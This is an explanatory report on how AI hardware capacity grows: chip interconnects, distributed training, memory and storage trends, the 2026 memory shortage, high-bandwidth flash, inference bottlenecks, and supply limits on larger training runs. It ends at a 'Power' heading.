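Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and they have to exchange data constantly. In a common arrangement, the chips form groups, each group holds a full copy of the model, and training repeats three steps:

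1. Each group runs different text through its copy and calculates a small adjustment to every weight.
2. The groups exchange their adjustments and average them.
3. Every group applies the average, so that the copies stay identical.

The adjustments take up about as much space as the model, or 200 gigabytes per copy for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. If 64 chips share a copy, each chip handles about 3 gigabytes and must send roughly twice that under a standard method of averaging. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second (a byte is eight bits), so the exchange takes about an eighth of a second. The same exchange would take nearly 18 minutes at the average US cable upload speed, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times.

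Chips within a group have to communicate even more. Each holds only part of the model, so they pass intermediate results back and forth at every layer. Manufacturers therefore put the fastest links within a single server or rack. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists link speeds of 450 gigabytes per second for Nvidia's H100 and 900 for the B200. Dating the chips to 2022 and 2024 gives growth of 1.41× a year, though a rate based on two products is very rough.

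The number of chips that share these links has grown more, from eight in an H100 server to 72 in Nvidia's GB200 rack. The combined bandwidth of each group therefore rose 18×, from 3.6 to about 65 terabytes per second. Suleyman gives around 130 terabytes per second for the 72-chip rack, probably counting traffic in both directions. Comparing that with the one-way figure for the H100 server would give growth of 36×, twice the true amount.

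Chips in different racks communicate over slower cluster networks. Suleyman gives the speeds of InfiniBand, a widely used type, as 200 gigabits per second in 2018, 400 in 2022 and 800 in 2025, which is growth of 1.22× a year. He expected 1.6 terabits per second in 2026. Including that doubling raises the rate to 1.30× a year and shortens the time needed for a hundredfold increase from 23 years to 18. The estimate changes this much because InfiniBand speeds rise in steps, so the rate depends on whether the period ends just before or just after one.

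New network speeds also take time to reach working systems. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 with a 400-gigabit cluster link, the same as the H100, although the B200's 16-bit computing speed is 2.3 times as high. The next version, the B300, has 800-gigabit links.

A cluster's total bandwidth can grow much faster than the bandwidth of its individual links, because companies keep adding chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each with 400 gigabits per second, has a total bandwidth of 40,000 terabits per second, about 18 times the capacity of all international internet links. But adding chips doesn't let each chip exchange data any faster.

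### Training across distant sites

Companies are also linking separate data centers to train models on more chips than one site can hold. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of the 100-billion-weight model and complete one training step per second. To exchange adjustments after every step, each site would have to send the other 200 gigabytes (1.6 terabits) per second.

The sites can reduce this traffic by exchanging less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps, then the sites average their weight changes and continue from the same point. The average traffic falls 500-fold, to 3.2 gigabits per second, less than half the capacity of GFiber's home plan. But the copies may drift apart between exchanges, so that the averaged model learns less from the same amount of computing.

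Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million weights.

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic more than the peak. To finish each exchange in five seconds, the two sites in the example would still need a link of 320 gigabits per second, which would sit idle most of the time. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and colleagues lowered the peak by sending the weights in portions, continuing to train during the transfers, and using fewer bits for each number. They reported similar quality to the original method on models with up to a few billion weights.

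These methods work only if each site can hold a complete copy of the model. Splitting one copy between distant sites is much harder, because the chips would have to wait for data from each other at every layer. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, and more bandwidth does not shorten that delay.

Where the methods work, they can matter more than faster hardware. At a growth rate of 1.22× a year, cluster links would take about 31 years to become 500 times as fast.

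## Measuring the growth of memory and storage

No single technology stores data quickly, cheaply and in bulk, so AI systems use several layers of memory and storage. The capacity of each layer is growing by at most about 25% a year. AI companies have increased their memory much faster than that, mainly by buying more of it, and in 2026 their purchases caused a severe shortage.

| Layer | Capacity | Read speed | Latency | Time to read it all |
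|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (one stack) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10 to 100 ns | 0.03 seconds |
| Ordinary memory (one DDR5 module) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10 to 100 ns | 1.3 seconds |
| Flash (one card) | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of thousands of ns | 17 minutes |
| Hard disk (one large drive) | 36,000 GB | about 0.3 GB/s | about 10 million ns | 33 hours |

The first three rows use figures from Ma and Patterson, and the last describes one of the largest drives of 2025.

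The memory on the processor chip itself sits above all of these and holds only the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 has a main cache of 50 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM. On-chip memory typically needs six transistors for each bit, while DRAM, the technology in both HBM and ordinary memory, needs one transistor and a capacitor. About a decade ago, the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without DRAM by filling large chips with on-chip memory. Language models soon became too large for that memory, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

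HBM is faster than ordinary memory because it sits beside the processor and has far more connections to it. The difference in speed matters for a model like Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights and takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A flash card could hold eight copies of the model, but it would need four seconds to deliver the 32 billion weights, or 16 gigabytes, that the model uses for each token. One HBM stack could deliver them in a hundredth of a second, but holding the whole model would take 11 stacks, more than the eight on Nvidia's newest chips.

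Slower memory and storage cost much less per gigabyte. Before the shortage, 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory cost $40 to $50 in Hong Kong shops, or about $3 per gigabyte, according to AFP's *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026). A common type of flash chip cost about 14 cents per gigabyte in January 2025, and large hard disks cost roughly 2 cents. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that the HBM3E generation of HBM cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in mid-2025.

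### How fast each layer is growing

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped | 4.1× | since 2022 | 3.3 |
| Memory bandwidth of one Nvidia chip | 1.33× | 2012 to 2022 | 16 |
| Flash capacity | 1.26× | recent trend | 20 |
| Capacity and bandwidth of one HBM stack | 1.24× | 2013 to 2026 | 22 |
| Capacity of one DRAM chip | under 1.15× | since 2014 | over 33 |
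| Capacity of one hard disk platter | 1.10× | 2014 to 2025 | nearly 50 |

The first generation of HBM, in 2013, held up to 4 gigabytes per stack and delivered 128 gigabytes per second. HBM4, in 2026, holds up to 64 gigabytes and delivers 2,048 gigabytes per second, so both capacity and bandwidth per stack have grown 16× in 13 years. (The stack in the first table is a smaller, slower version of HBM4.)

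Capacity grew because manufacturers stacked four times as many DRAM chips, each holding four times as much. Bandwidth grew because each stack now has twice as many data pins, each eight times as fast. But the maximum stack height has stayed at 16 chips since 2023, and HBM4's pins are slightly slower than HBM3E's, so the latest increase in bandwidth came entirely from doubling the number of pins.

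Taller stacks are also harder to make. Ma and Patterson show the price of HBM per gigabyte rising 1.35× from 2023 to 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Their HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast.

The capacity of individual DRAM chips once quadrupled every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, is taking more than ten years. At the old rates, capacity would have grown between 16× and 256× in the 12 years to 2026. Flash capacity, by contrast, still doubles about every three years.

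The largest slowdown has been in hard disks. Kryder's law, the observation that disk density was growing exponentially and faster than Moore's law, is named after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. According to a 2005 *Scientific American* article, bits per square inch had grown 50-million-fold since 1956, or about 1.44× a year. In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim projected that if growth continued at 40 percent a year, a small drive with two platters (the disks inside it) would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020, but such drives held about 2 terabytes that year.

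Seagate's 8-terabyte drive of late 2014 held about 1.3 terabytes per platter, and its 36-terabyte drive of January 2025 held 3.6, an increase of only about 10 percent a year. Total capacity grew 16 percent a year because Seagate also went from six platters to ten.

Growth in density slowed because very small magnetic regions can lose their data through ordinary heat. More stable materials solve that problem but are harder to write to, so Seagate's newest drives heat each spot with a laser while writing. The company didn't sell such drives in large numbers until the 2020s.

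### The memory wall

Processor speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A program that kept both the processor and the memory of a 2012 chip fully busy would therefore run only 17 times as fast on a 2022 chip, and the newer processor would be idle almost 80 percent of the time.

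In May 2026, however, Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1× a year, while their total computing power was growing 3.4×. Each extra chip adds both bandwidth and computing power, so the number of chips cannot explain why bandwidth grew faster. The average chip sold must have gained about 1.2× a year in bandwidth relative to its computing speed (4.1 ÷ 3.4).

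Both findings can be true because they cover different periods and different chips. The 80× and 17× figures compare chip designs up to 2022. Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth by multiplying the number of each chip sold since then by that chip's bandwidth, so the total depends on which chips customers bought.

Many buyers switched to chips with more memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, but 76 percent more memory and about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that H200s rose from about 5 percent of combined H100 and H200 shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025. The later B200 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's five. Its bandwidth is about 2.4 times the H100's, which roughly matches the increase in 16-bit computing speed.

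Adding memory makes a chip more expensive, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts HBM at 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Newer chips also don't always have more bandwidth. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips does 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and has 54 percent more memory capacity, but the same bandwidth.

Epoch AI's range for bandwidth growth, 4.0× to 4.5×, is only just above 3.4×. But the two trends are based on much the same sales estimates, so an error in the number of chips would affect both and largely cancel out when they are compared.

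The 4.1× rate is a less reliable guide to the next few years because it includes the rush for H100s in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing power has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. If bandwidth's annual growth factor is still 1.2 times that of computing power, bandwidth is now growing about 3× a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years instead of 3.3.

### The shortage of 2026

Memory makers can produce HBM or ordinary DRAM on the same production lines. As AI companies bought more of both, prices rose faster than almost anyone had forecast. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 18 to 23 percent in the last quarter of that year. They rose 45 to 50 percent, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

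The largest increases came in the first half of 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast a rise of 90 to 95 percent for the first quarter, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) one of 58 to 63 percent for the second. For the third quarter, the forecast in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) was 13 to 18 percent. Multiplying the midpoints for all four quarters gives the increase over a year:

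1.475 × 1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155 ≈ 5.3×

Three of those four numbers are forecasts, but sales figures provide a check. Global DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. This average includes HBM, which was already expensive and probably rose less in price.

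Shipments rose only slightly, so most of the extra memory for AI was diverted from other buyers. The computer maker Framework had to reduce the memory in PCs that customers had already ordered, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*.

Flash and hard disks became scarce too. IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* (2026) reported that by February, Seagate and Western Digital had sold nearly all their hard disks for 2026. By September, prices for both hard disks and solid-state drives, which use flash, had doubled, according to Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026).

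Some reports gave much larger price increases for flash because they followed particular products or contracts. The price of one older type of flash chip rose 14-fold, from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*. But the flash industry's total revenue was about five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, so the average price can't have risen more than about fivefold over that year unless shipments fell.

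The price of the same older chip fell 8 percent in November, its first drop in 23 months. This is weak evidence that the flash shortage is ending, because customers were switching to other types of flash. TrendForce expected prices for the data center drives that AI companies buy to rise faster in the last quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Forecasts for 2027 also conflict. Edaily's *내년 D램 공급난 지속…낸드는 가격 하락 전환 전망* (2026) reported a forecast that flash prices will fall while DRAM remains short, but the research firm Counterpoint expects flash to stay scarce through 2027.

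DRAM is likely to stay scarce until new factories open in 2028. Counterpoint expects production capacity to grow 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, or about 1.22× a year. The shortage may change the design of AI chips. Nvidia was reportedly considering HBM stacks of eight DRAM chips instead of 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same amount of DRAM would supply 50 percent more processors.

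A price surge this large can distort even a very long trend. In January 1985, memory for a personal computer cost $880,000 per gigabyte, according to historical data reproduced by Ma and Patterson. Just before the surge, the Hong Kong price was about $3 per gigabyte, so the amount of memory a dollar buys had grown about 1.37× a year since 1985. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold in 15 years. By August 2026 the Hong Kong price had risen to about $12, which lowers the average growth rate since 1985 to 1.31× a year and lengthens the time needed for a hundredfold increase to 17 years.

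### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a proposed way to give AI chips much more memory without adding DRAM. The flash maker SanDisk introduced it in 2025, and SK Hynix later joined its development. Manufacturers would stack flash chips beside the processor, as they do with DRAM in HBM, and read from many parts of the stack at once. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, one stack would deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second, the same speed as the HBM4 stack in the first table, and hold 512 gigabytes, which is enough for all of Kimi K2.6.

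Flash suits data that the chip reads often and rarely changes. Weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so they are an obvious candidate. Ma and Patterson also suggest large reference collections, such as a copy of the web for an AI search service or billions of lines of code for a programming assistant.

HBF would take thousands of nanoseconds to respond to each request, far longer than HBM. The chip can hide much of this delay by requesting data early when its next reads are predictable, as they often are for weights. Small, scattered reads are harder to handle because flash delivers at least 4,096 bytes at a time, while HBM can deliver as few as 32. A program that needs 32 bytes from each of many places would waste more than 99 percent of what it reads from flash, and the useful bandwidth of the HBF stack would fall from 1,638 gigabytes per second to about 13.

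Flash has not yet reached the planned speed either. Son, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* that two existing types of fast flash deliver only 87 and 262 gigabytes per second from 16 chips. They simulated processors with HBF in place of most or all of their HBM. At the planned speed, a single processor with HBF could run models that need at least four processors with HBM, and in most cases it served more users at once than each processor in an eight-processor HBM system. At 350 gigabytes per second per stack, which they considered realistic for existing technology, the HBF systems often served fewer users than the HBM system. Up to 95 percent of the extra capacity went unused because the processors could not read it fast enough.

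Writing is the more serious limit. Flash wears out as it is rewritten, and even a durable type lasts only about 100,000 cycles. Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, assume a stack of 375 gigabytes that can read 1,000 gigabytes per second but write only 8. Its lifetime under constant writing would be:

375 GB × 100,000 cycles ÷ 8 GB/s ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days

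To last three years, the stack could average only about 0.4 gigabytes of writes per second. The KV cache is a problem because the model adds to it with every token. When Son and colleagues kept the cache in flash, most of their simulated systems needed far more than 100,000 write-and-erase cycles within three years.

Better scheduling can reduce wear on flash memory. Yu and colleagues simulated a system that put new data in HBM first and moved older parts of the KV cache to flash. When it handled requests in order of arrival, the flash lasted an estimated 0.99 years. They then gave priority to requests whose earlier text was still in the cache, and admitted new ones only while 10 percent of the memory remained free. The system rewrote the cache less often, and the estimated lifetime rose to 13.6 years.

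Whether HBF is worth its drawbacks also depends on the model. In the same simulations, replacing half of the HBM with flash made a small model slower, even with the better scheduling. For a much larger model handling long conversations, the same replacement cut the total time by 82 percent, because HBM had been too small to hold the caches.

If HBF works as planned, it would provide a large one-time gain in capacity. A 512-gigabyte stack holds eight times as much as the largest HBM4 stack, a gain that would take HBM about ten years at its past growth rate. After the initial jump, HBF capacity would grow with flash, at about 1.26× a year, only slightly faster than HBM's 1.24×.

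## Combining the rates to find what a system can deliver

Computing power, bandwidth and storage have grown at different rates for decades, so a single figure for how powerful systems have become is misleading. Hilbert and López (2011) estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* how fast each grew worldwide from 1986 to 2007. The last two columns follow from their rates.

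| Capacity | Growth per year | Total growth, 1986 to 2007 | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 1.58× | about 15,000× | 10 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 1.28× | about 180× | 19 |
| Stored information | 1.23× | 77× | 22 |
| Broadcasting | 1.06× | 3.4× | 79 |

Between 1986 and 2007, computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold, roughly 80 times as much as telecommunication capacity. Hilbert and López found that general-purpose computing capacity per person doubled every 18 months, while the capacity of machines built for particular tasks, such as graphics processors, doubled every 14. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes about ten years for general-purpose computing and just under eight for the specialized machines.

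An AI system needs several of these resources at once, and which one limits it depends on the job. Averaging their growth rates would therefore not show how much more the system can deliver.

### The two phases of inference

Computing power usually limits prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode, when it writes the answer. Epoch AI quantified both phases in May 2026 for the model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At peak, the rack does 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second and reads 576 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory. Reading all 500 gigabytes of the model's weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. The model uses 32 billion weights for each token, which requires 64 billion operations, so the rack could do the arithmetic for about 9,800 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once.

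A single prompt of 8,000 tokens comes close to that number. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the text before it, adds more arithmetic and brings the total arithmetic time to about 1 millisecond. Computing power then limits prefill even with one user. In decode, each user adds only one token each time the weights are read, so with 100 users the arithmetic on the weights takes about 1 percent as long as reading them.

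For each phase, Epoch AI counts only the slower of the two:

time = the longer of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

Often one of the two times is so much longer that adding the other barely changes the total. When they are similar, the chip can load the next layer's weights while it calculates the current layer.

Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that prefill keeps interrupting decode when the same chips do both. With separate groups, the operator can tune each group for its own bottleneck.

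### One rack serving Kimi K2.6

Suppose that B users each send the rack a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000. Epoch AI's figures, in milliseconds for the whole batch, are:

| Phase | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0B | 0.9 + 0.0005B |
| Decode | 0.5B | 868 + 0.5B |
| Total | 1.5B | 869 + 0.5B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time the rack takes to read all the weights 1,000 times, once for each token in an answer, and it is the same for one user or a thousand. The 0.5B is the time spent reading the KV caches. Each user's cache averages about 265 megabytes during decode, and the rack rereads it for every token, which takes roughly half a millisecond per user over the whole answer.

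Epoch AI gives two figures for the arithmetic in decode, 0.3B in one step and 0.5B in the combined formula. Recalculating it from the model's published dimensions gives about 0.28B, which supports the lower figure. With the lower figure, the total would be 1.3B instead of 1.5B, and the rack's maximum output would be about 15 percent higher. Using the higher figure is more cautious, and the choice has little effect on which resource runs short first.

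The rack can start reading the next batch of prompts while it writes the current answers, a technique known as chunked prefill. Prefill leaves most of the bandwidth idle and decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, so the two fit together well. The time for a batch is then roughly the longer of the two totals:

tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ (the longer of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B, in seconds)

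The two totals are equal at 869 users. With fewer users, moving data takes longer than arithmetic, and each extra user raises output because each read of the weights serves more people. With more, arithmetic takes longer, so output stays at about 667,000 tokens per second and adding users makes everyone wait longer. At 869 users, overlapping the phases shortens the batch from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3.

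Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core architecture. The best fit had the chips reaching 65 percent of their peak computing speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the formulas leave out. After these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for the rack fell to 400,000 tokens per second. (It gives the uncorrected estimate as 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another, but the correction is much larger than that difference.)

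Longer prompts reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Making prompts 16 times as long therefore cuts output 40-fold, mainly because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. A claim that a system can serve a hundred times as many requests means little unless the requests stay the same length.

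### Multiplying one resource by 100

The same formulas show what happens if an engineer could make one part of the rack 100 times better and leave the rest alone.

| Change to the rack | Tokens per second with 100 users | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109,000 | 667,000 |
| 100× FLOP/s | 109,000 (no gain) | 1.9 million (2.9×) |
| 100× bandwidth | 667,000 (6.1×) | 667,000 (no gain) |
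| 100× both | 10.9 million (100×) | 66.7 million (100×) |

With 100 times the FLOP/s, the arithmetic for a full rack takes almost no time, but the rack still has to read every user's cache for every token. The 869 milliseconds matter less as the number of users rises, so the time per user approaches 0.5 milliseconds instead of 1.5, and output can at most triple. With the lower figure for decode arithmetic, the limit would be 2.6×.

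The rack also runs out of memory before its output reaches 3× the original. It has 13.4 terabytes, and the weights leave 12.9 of them for caches. Each token takes about 35 kilobytes, so a user with 9,000 tokens needs about 315 megabytes, and the rack has room for some 41,000 users. With that many users, it produces the 1.9 million tokens per second in the table. Chunked prefill can roughly halve the number of users, because the next batch's caches fill while the current batch's are still in use, but output would still be about 2.8× the original.

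With a hundredfold increase in bandwidth, the rack reaches its maximum output with about six users instead of 869, so it could give a small number of people very fast answers. The maximum itself does not rise, because arithmetic was already the limit. Whether the extra bandwidth is worth anything to an operator therefore depends on how busy the rack is and how much customers will pay for speed.

Raising both gives the full hundredfold gain only if the delay per token also falls. If that delay stays at 5 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes at least five seconds. Without the delay, 100 users could in theory each receive an answer of that length in about 9 milliseconds.

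The delay also makes memory capacity more important. Suppose every user must get at least 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI considers roughly the minimum acceptable speed. With the realistic efficiencies and the delay included, the formulas give the present rack about 360,000 tokens per second, shared by some 10,000 users. With 100 times the FLOP/s and bandwidth but the same memory, the rack would have room for only 41,000 users. It would generate a token for each of them about every six milliseconds, or 6.9 million tokens per second in total, which is only 19 times the present output. To reach the full 100 times, it would have to serve about a million users at once, which would require about 24 times its present memory.

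Software can recover some of this. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output when bandwidth is the limit, and multiplies output over the whole request by 1.6 to 2. If each delay also covered three tokens instead of one, the gain in the example would rise from 19× to about 38×, ignoring the arithmetic used to check wrong predictions.

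Faster hardware has done little to reduce the delays so far. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two to three times with each generation of chips, but memory latency has not improved. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a server with eight B200 chips could send one user of the model GLM-5 about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest conventional system in SemiAnalysis' tests reached 181 tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. TileRT, a program that combines the many small steps of decode into one continuous run, reached 340 on an eight-chip server, but it can serve only one user at a time.

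The same rule applies to growth rates. In Epoch AI's model, the world's total inference capacity grows 3.4× a year, in line with computing power, even though memory bandwidth is growing faster. Capacity can temporarily grow at closer to the bandwidth rate while bandwidth is the bottleneck. At the slower growth rates since 2024, a hundredfold increase in output would eventually take 5.0 years, the time computing power takes to grow that much, even though bandwidth would get there in 4.2.

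If the ratio of bandwidth to computing power keeps growing by 1.2× a year, after five years a rack like this one would reach its arithmetic limit at about 270 users instead of 869. Extra FLOP/s would then be more useful than they are now, at least for requests of this length.

### The Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents cannot capture any of this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative from Epoch AI in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once.

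The standard request in the index resembles one step in a long task. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes a model that has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones. With Kimi K2.6, each such request would need about 9 gigabytes of memory for its cache, so the GB200 rack could hold only about 1,400 at a time, compared with 41,000 of the shorter requests.

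By this measure, one GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold to date. It estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6× in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90 percent range 4.2× to 5.1×), compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing power.

Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of total computing power in mid-2026 but about 73 percent of the capacity for agent work. For the same peak speed, they therefore had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of the other chips combined.

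At 4.6× a year, a hundredfold increase takes three years, compared with 4.8 years at 2.6×. But the faster rate is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total should slow toward 3.3× even if sales keep growing at that pace. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large, and much of the switch between them happened during the year measured.

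The index also depends on the request it assumes. A chatbot that answers short questions needs much less memory per user, so its operator would probably gain less from the new chips than the index suggests. Because the index is a calculation, it also leaves out how well the software uses each chip.

### Measured gains between chip generations

Gains measured on real systems have been even larger. Patel, Quilici and Shan ran open models on close to 1,000 chips and found that a GB300 rack produced up to 100 times as many tokens per chip as H100s. This is far more than the difference in the chips' specifications. A GB300 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, and its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic is about 7.6 times the H100's in 8-bit.

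Part of the 100× gain came from the number format, since the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit ones. When both used 8 bits, the maximum gain was 65×. The earlier GB200 was up to 55 times as productive as the H100 when each user received 75 tokens per second.

Much of the rest probably came from the links between chips. Fast links connect all 72 chips in a GB300 rack but only eight H100s, so an operator can spread a large model across more chips. Each chip then holds and reads a smaller part of the weights and has more memory left for caches.

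A comparison of GB200 racks with eight-chip B200 servers supports this explanation, because the two use closely related chips. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Serving users this fast requires small batches, which fit within eight chips.

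A gain can also look enormous when it is measured at a speed where the older system produces very little. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A new chip that produced 4,000 tokens per second at the higher speed would have 20 times the output there, even if it had only twice the output at the lower speed. The largest ratio in a chart of many speeds is therefore a poor guide to the average gain.

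Costs reduce the ratio further. According to a summary on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, Blackwell produces 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, depending on the speed. The low end is the safer choice for forecasting prices unless the service needs fast answers.

Coding agents give a more realistic test, because they reuse long conversations and call other programs between steps. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of the coding tool Claude Code on several kinds of chips. On the model Qwen3.5, Nvidia's B300 using 4-bit numbers delivered 12 times as much per dollar as the H100. Over the roughly three years between the two chips, that is 2.3× a year, still well above the 1.49× annual growth in peak performance per dollar.

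The results varied between models, partly because of software. On MiniMax M3, eight-chip servers did better per dollar than the 72-chip racks. The program that assigned requests to chips had become a bottleneck on the racks, and nobody had yet tuned the software to spread this model across many chips. Quilici and colleagues expected further improvements, so rankings like this can change within months without new hardware.

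They also measured the effect of memory capacity. The B300 has 50 percent more high-bandwidth memory than the B200, but on DeepSeek V4 Pro it had room for nearly twice as much cache, about 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. The weights take up a similar amount of space on both chips, so most of the extra memory goes to caches. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300 server found 91 percent of the earlier text it needed in high-bandwidth memory. The B200 server found only 73 percent there with 196 sessions, and fetched nearly 20 percent from slower ordinary memory.

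Too little memory can also rule out a system. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server. An operator would have to join several servers, however much the chips' FLOP/s increased.

Early results for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that contains the VR200, show how widely estimates of a single step can differ:

- In the MLPerf industry benchmark, a system of 72 VR200 chips was 95 percent faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).
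- On Kimi K3, a Vera Rubin rack produced over ten times as many tokens per watt as a GB300 rack at the same response speed. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* described this result as preliminary.
- In its own run of the AgentX test, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each user receiving 160 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

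These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the first measures speed on a standard test, while the other two measure output for a given amount of electricity at a required response speed. Nvidia's figure is also a maximum, at a response speed where the GB300 may have been close to its limit. For a typical workload, a gain of about 2× per chip is the better starting point, since it is close to the 2.2× that Epoch AI calculated separately. The larger figures are relevant to an operator that is short of electricity and sells fast answers.

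## Checking whether supply allows another hundredfold increase

Grok 4's training run, still the largest known to Epoch AI, used 5×10^26 FLOP, so a hundredfold increase means a run of 5×10^28 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a developer will finish such a run around May 2028. A forecaster can check that date by comparing what the run needs with the likely supply of electricity, chips, data and money.

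In 2024 Epoch AI made this comparison for a run four times as large, 2×10^29 FLOP, and concluded that it would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of 5×10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 0.4 to 40 |
| Chip manufacture | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 2 to 100 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 1.2 to 4,000 |
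| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | 60 to 2,000 |

In its forecast, power runs short first and chips second. Power is also the only input for which the low estimate is too small for a training run of 5×10^28 operations.

The result depends on the starting point. If unannounced runs have already brought the record to about 5×10^27, a hundredfold increase means 5×10^29, which is two and a half times the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible.

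### Power

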